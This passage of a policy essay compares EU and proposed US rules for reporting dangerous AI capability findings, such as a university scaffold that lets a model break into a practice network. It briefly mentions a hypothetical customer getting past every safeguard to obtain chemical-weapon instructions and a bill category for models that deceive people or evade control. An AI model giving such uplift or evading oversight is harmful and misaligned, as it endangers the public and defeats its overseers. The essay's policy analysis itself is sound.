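The EU therefore treats a serious capability finding as a reason to revise a report. This suits a lasting capability better than an incident form does, because the developer has to reconsider the model's risks as a whole. It is less useful as a warning, because the code sets no fixed number of days for telling the AI Office about a newly discovered danger, and an updated report doesn't by itself alert the hospitals or water companies that an attacker might target.

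The code makes it easier for outsiders to supply the evidence. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or publications if the evaluators follow certain rules. SB 53 gives California's researchers no comparable protection.

Developers that haven't signed the code don't have to follow its timetable. Article 55 still requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Article 53 requires them to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. They have to give this documentation to the AI Office only on request, so the Office might not learn of a finding unless it already had a reason to ask.

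### The Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't need a serious incident to use these powers. A panel of independent scientific experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then evaluate the model. A researcher who couldn't persuade a developer to update its Model Report could take the evidence to the panel, although the panel wouldn't have to act on it.

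Developers of models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply with the Act. OpenAI's o3 is one of these models. If someone discovered a new dangerous ability in it before the 2027 deadline, the Act might not yet require OpenAI to update anything.

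## Proposals to make capability findings reportable, and the objections

A bill in the US Congress would make some dangerous capabilities reportable in their own right. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House in June. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover, giving particular weight to whether a model has the abilities the bill makes reportable. A covered developer would have to file a report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" had occurred.

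Some of this activity resembles the incidents in state laws, such as the theft of a model's parameters. Four other categories go further:

- **Cyber, subparagraph (C):** capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- **AI research, (D):** evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences could be serious
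- **Weapons, (E):** capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by giving uplift to those who would otherwise lack the ability
- **Near misses, (F):** cases where one of the listed incidents or harms was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it

The cyber and weapons categories don't require an attack or injury, but they apply only if the scale, speed or sophistication could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The bill exempts some behavior that testers elicit, but only in its category for models that deceive people or evade control. A dangerous capability that appears in a test therefore counts, including in the developer's own tests before release if Commerce has already designated the model.

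The university researcher's break-in to a practice network could fall under the cyber category if the network was realistic enough. It wouldn't be a near miss, because no real network was likely to be harmed. A better example is a customer who gets past every safeguard and obtains working instructions for a chemical weapon but doesn't want to make one. The bill specifically mentions a user's lack of intent as luck that doesn't excuse the developer from reporting.

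The AI research category is oddly narrow. Engineers normally ask a model to do research, so an ability that appears only when they ask might not count as "unprompted", even if it greatly speeds up their work.

### A capability does not "occur"

Moran's bill lists capabilities but starts the seven-day reporting period when the developer believes that reportable activity "has occurred". That phrase suits events such as break-ins, but is hard to apply to an ability. A court could take it to mean the first time the model shows the ability, or the moment the developer concludes that the model has it. The difference matters most for older models. If a developer already knew in 2025 that its model could help with cyberattacks, it is unclear whether the developer would have to report this once the law took effect. Replacing "has occurred" with "exists" for the capability categories would make clear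 that it must, but developers would then have to report many other capabilities they had long known about.

The bill would also require a developer to report a severe ability whether or not it had predicted the ability. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity before releasing it. If the bill had been in force and had covered Astra, OpenAI would have had to report that ability immediately. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had anything new to report if a university had later built a better scaffold for the model.

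Supplemental reports might solve part of this problem. Developers would have to send them as more material information became available, so Commerce could judge later findings against the dated first report. To make that possible, the first report would have to include the scaffold, the computing budget and the number of attempts. The bill requires a description of the capability and the date or period of its discovery. It does not require those other details, but the Secretary could add them.

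People who fine-tune a covered model would count as developers if Commerce determined that their changes caused the model to meet one of its thresholds. This is better than a threshold based only on computing power, because it could include retraining that takes little computing power but makes a model dangerous, and would exclude harmless retraining that takes a lot. But a model is "covered" only if Commerce has already designated it, so it isn't clear that someone who retrains a small, undesignated model until it becomes dangerous would count as a developer. Commerce could designate the new version, but it would first have to find out about it. The definition probably excludes people who build scaffolds, because they don't alter the model.

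### Independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill in July. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the term "critical safety incident" from the state laws but removes the requirement of harm from two categories. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or a loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. No category covers a capability alone, so the bill wouldn't require a developer to report the researcher's finding.

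Another part of the FRONTIER Act could still bring the finding to the government. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It would also have to send a report within seven days if it determined that new information or "emergent model capabilities" had invalidated an earlier favorable finding or a statement in the developer's response to an assessment.

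The verifier would therefore compare a discovery with an earlier record, which Moran's bill doesn't require anyone to do. The verifier would also have a reason to report, because it could lose its license for failing to identify that a model it had verified was inadequately protected. But the developer chooses its verifier, and the rules against conflicts of interest would have to be strong enough to offset that.

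The FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable risk rather loosely, as catastrophic risk that a model's expected benefits outweigh. If someone found a new way to attack networks with a model, its developer could argue that the model had become so useful that the benefits still outweighed the risk. Smaller developers wouldn't need a verifier, so relying on verifiers would miss many findings about their models.

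Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and to notify a government agency of incidents afterwards. If the case stated specific limits on the model's abilities, it could serve as another baseline, which a later finding could contradict.

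A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would be less useful for capability findings. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only incidents that occur outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. The university's experiment would almost certainly count as structured testing. Moran, whose own bill relies on test results, is also a sponsor of this one.

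### Where the bills stand

No federal duty of this kind was in force in early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent Obernolte and Trahan's bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on July 23. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be eligible for a floor vote in December.

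By late November, the sponsors were still changing how the bill would limit state laws. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the original version would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Under that version, California could not have expanded its own law to cover capabilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised summary on November 19, under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive, but had not yet released the full text.

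Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in November but that the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. For now, the White House relies on an accord it signed with AI companies in September, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary.

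### Four triggers and one finding

A law could require a report when a model crosses a fixed danger threshold, when a finding departs from the developer's baseline, when the developer changes its own risk rating, or when a scheduled update is due. For example, suppose the company whose model failed all ten pre-release runs of a cyber exercise released the model on January 1, and on June 1 a university emails the company logs showing four successes in ten runs with a new scaffold. Suppose also that the law allows seven days for an urgent report and requires updates every six months. Under all four triggers, the university has no duty to report.

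| Trigger | Who reports, and when | What it tends to miss | What it tends to over-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | The developer, by June 8, if the logs convince it that the model has a listed ability | Large gains that stay below the threshold or begin above it | Abilities the authority already knows about |
| Departure from the baseline | The developer or its verifier, within seven days of concluding that the result contradicts the record | Dangerous abilities that the developer predicted | Surprising but harmless abilities |
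| Change of risk rating | The developer, whenever it finishes reassessing the model | Gains within one level, and all gains by a model at the top level | Precautionary changes with little new evidence |
| Scheduled update | The developer, on July 1 | Urgent findings, since one made on July 2 could wait six months | Updates with nothing new in them |

Under a danger threshold, the company's ten failures are irrelevant. If the exercise closely resembles a well-defended company network, four successes in ten should be enough to require a report, and even one might be. Ten successes should not require a report if the exercise is meant for first-year students. Such a threshold is hard to write because words such as "materially" leave a developer to decide whether an exercise resembles the real world closely enough, while a named test with a required success rate soon goes out of date.

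A baseline drawn from the company's earlier runs is hard to contradict if there were few of them. If the company had failed ten times and the law required a result clearly higher than those failures allow, the university would need about six successes in ten at the usual 5% standard. If the company had failed 100 times, two successes in ten would be enough. Perversely, a company that tests less would be less likely to have to report. The law could fix this by treating any severe ability as unexpected unless the developer had specifically predicted it. The university's four successes would then count.

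Requiring a report when the developer changes its own rating would set a clear date and generate few reports, but the developer would control the date. After receiving the logs, it could spend months deciding whether they justify a higher rating, much as General Motors delayed over its ignition switches. A developer can also raise the rating before there is firm evidence, as OpenAI did with its precautionary High rating for Astra in biology.

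Scheduled updates are too slow to be the only warning, but they leave no room for argument over whether a report is due. They also work as a backup for findings that a developer was slow to recognize, if the law requires the updates to cover evidence from outsiders.

The danger threshold and the baseline have opposite weaknesses, so a law could combine them. A developer would report any ability above the threshold unless the authority already had adequate information about it, as US chemical companies do with toxicity. In the example, the authority would know only about the ten failures, so the company would have to report the university's result if the exercise was serious enough. It couldn't avoid reporting by arguing that the four successes might be luck.

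### Too many reports, or too little testing

One objection to compulsory reporting is that the authority would receive more test results than it could use. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing of information about capabilities partly for this reason. But the number of first reports might be manageable. If ten developers each released six models a year, and every model had a reportable ability in each of cybersecurity, weapons and AI research, the authority would receive 180 first reports a year. The Environmental Protection Agency receives about three times as many notices about chemicals.

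Supplemental reports are a greater risk, because people improve scaffolds all the time. Moran's bill allows fines of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately, so cautious lawyers would probably report every improvement that might be material. The bill tells Commerce to avoid ambiguity and duplication, but doesn't define a material improvement. The bill could instead require an update only when a model completes a more serious type of task, or when its success rate on a listed task at least doubles. Either rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers could apply it without asking a lawyer about each new result.

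Another objection is that a company can't report what it hasn't discovered, so a reporting duty could discourage testing. The objection is strong against Moran's bill, under which the seven-day reporting period begins only when the developer knows or reasonably believes it has something to report. A law could borrow the consumer-product rule's presumption that a company has investigated diligently. That would stop a developer from leaving the university's email unread, but it wouldn't make the developer run experiments when nobody had raised a concern.

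A duty to report dangerous capabilities needs to be paired with a duty to test for them. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to assess whether their models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the largest would also have a verifier with access to unpublished records. The largest developers could still test badly, but they would have to explain their methods to the verifier, who could lose a license for accepting poor ones.

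Developers may also test and report more readily if they don't fear that a report will become evidence against them. Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. A victim could still sue using evidence from another source. This protection is much stronger than what US chemical companies or European software companies have. It gives developers a good reason to be frank, but it also limits how the government can use what it learns.

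A baseline trigger could also discourage developers from writing precise system cards, unless the law treated abilities the cards didn't predict as unexpected. Developers might also give outside researchers less access, since every successful experiment could require a report. Moran's bill doesn't protect researchers from losing their accounts, so a law that depends on their discoveries would need to add that protection.

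### Secrets, rivals and open models

A notice could be dangerous if attackers learned from it which scaffold to build. Moran's bill would exempt reports from public-records laws and require Commerce to protect sensitive material. But Commerce could share the information with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk.

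Most of those people don't need to know how the attack works. The developer could put the model version, the type of target and the success rate in the notice, and give the scaffold and logs only to the few specialists who have to repeat the test. Intelligence agencies carry out cyberattacks as well as defend against them. The US government already has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it learns about or keep them for its own use. An agency that received a capability report could also be tempted to keep it for its own use, so the law should state who has to warn the likely victims.

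Developers also object to reporting an ability that their rivals' models already have. Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Fable 5, saying that restricting one model does little good if attackers can immediately switch to another.

The bills differ on this argument. The weapons category in Moran's bill applies to uplift for people who would not otherwise have the ability, so a developer could argue that anyone can already get the same help from a public model. The FRONTIER Act excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if it is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook containing the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot.

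That second approach makes more sense for reporting. If five models can break into hospital networks, the hospitals are in more danger than if only one can, and an authority that exempts shared abilities might never hear about any of them. It would also miss the gradual increase in risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about. That an ability is shared should instead affect how the authority responds, since it is a good reason to warn all the developers and often a good reason not to suspend only one.

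Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would apply to modified versions of a restricted model unless the order excluded them, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else with a copy could keep using it. The developer could stop offering new downloads and ask hosting sites to remove the model, which would make copies a little harder to find.

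A report about an open-weight model can still be useful. Network owners could strengthen their defenses, and the developer could test its next model by retraining a copy on similar data before deciding whether to publish the weights. But the report comes too late for the most effective remedy, keeping the weights private. An authority that wants to influence that decision needs to hear about dormant abilities before release, as Moran's bill would require for any model that Commerce had already designated.

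### What an authority could do with a report

A report's practical value depends largely on whether someone can act on it. *Deployment corrections*, the 2023 plan by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, recommends that developers agree with business customers in advance on responses such as limiting requests, forbidding certain uses or shutting a model down. Customers then know that a model they rely on may suddenly become slower or unavailable.

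The right response depends on the details in the report. If a model completes an attack once in 1,000 attempts, limiting the number of requests could help a great deal. With the university's scaffold, an attacker would need only two or three attempts, so a limit would achieve little unless it was strict enough to annoy ordinary users. The developer would do better to restrict hacking tasks to customers it has checked, or to block the long sequences of actions that the scaffold depends on. An authority that learned only that the model "has cyber capabilities" couldn't choose sensibly between these measures.

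The authority could also do things the developer can't do alone. It could ask government testers to repeat the university's experiment, then give the scaffold confidentially to other developers to try on their own models. It could warn hospitals and water companies about the type of weakness the model exploits, without naming the model. It could do all of this without finding that the developer did anything wrong.

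Forcing a reluctant developer to act would be harder. Moran's bill lets the government use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, but not to regulate the developer that submitted it. An order to restrict a model could count as either, and the developer would surely challenge it. The bill's enforcement powers are mainly for making companies file complete reports.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Four successes on a practice network would rarely meet that standard. According to the summary from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government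 press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

By contrast, Broadband Breakfast reports that the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its system after a covered incident, but a discovery made in a structured test wouldn't count as one. The bill that would collect the most capability findings therefore gives the government the least clear authority to act on them, while the stronger powers in other bills could be used only in an emergency or after an incident. A more useful law would include an intermediate power, such as requiring the developer to repeat the test by a deadline, explain how it will respond to the result, and limit the riskiest uses in the meantime.
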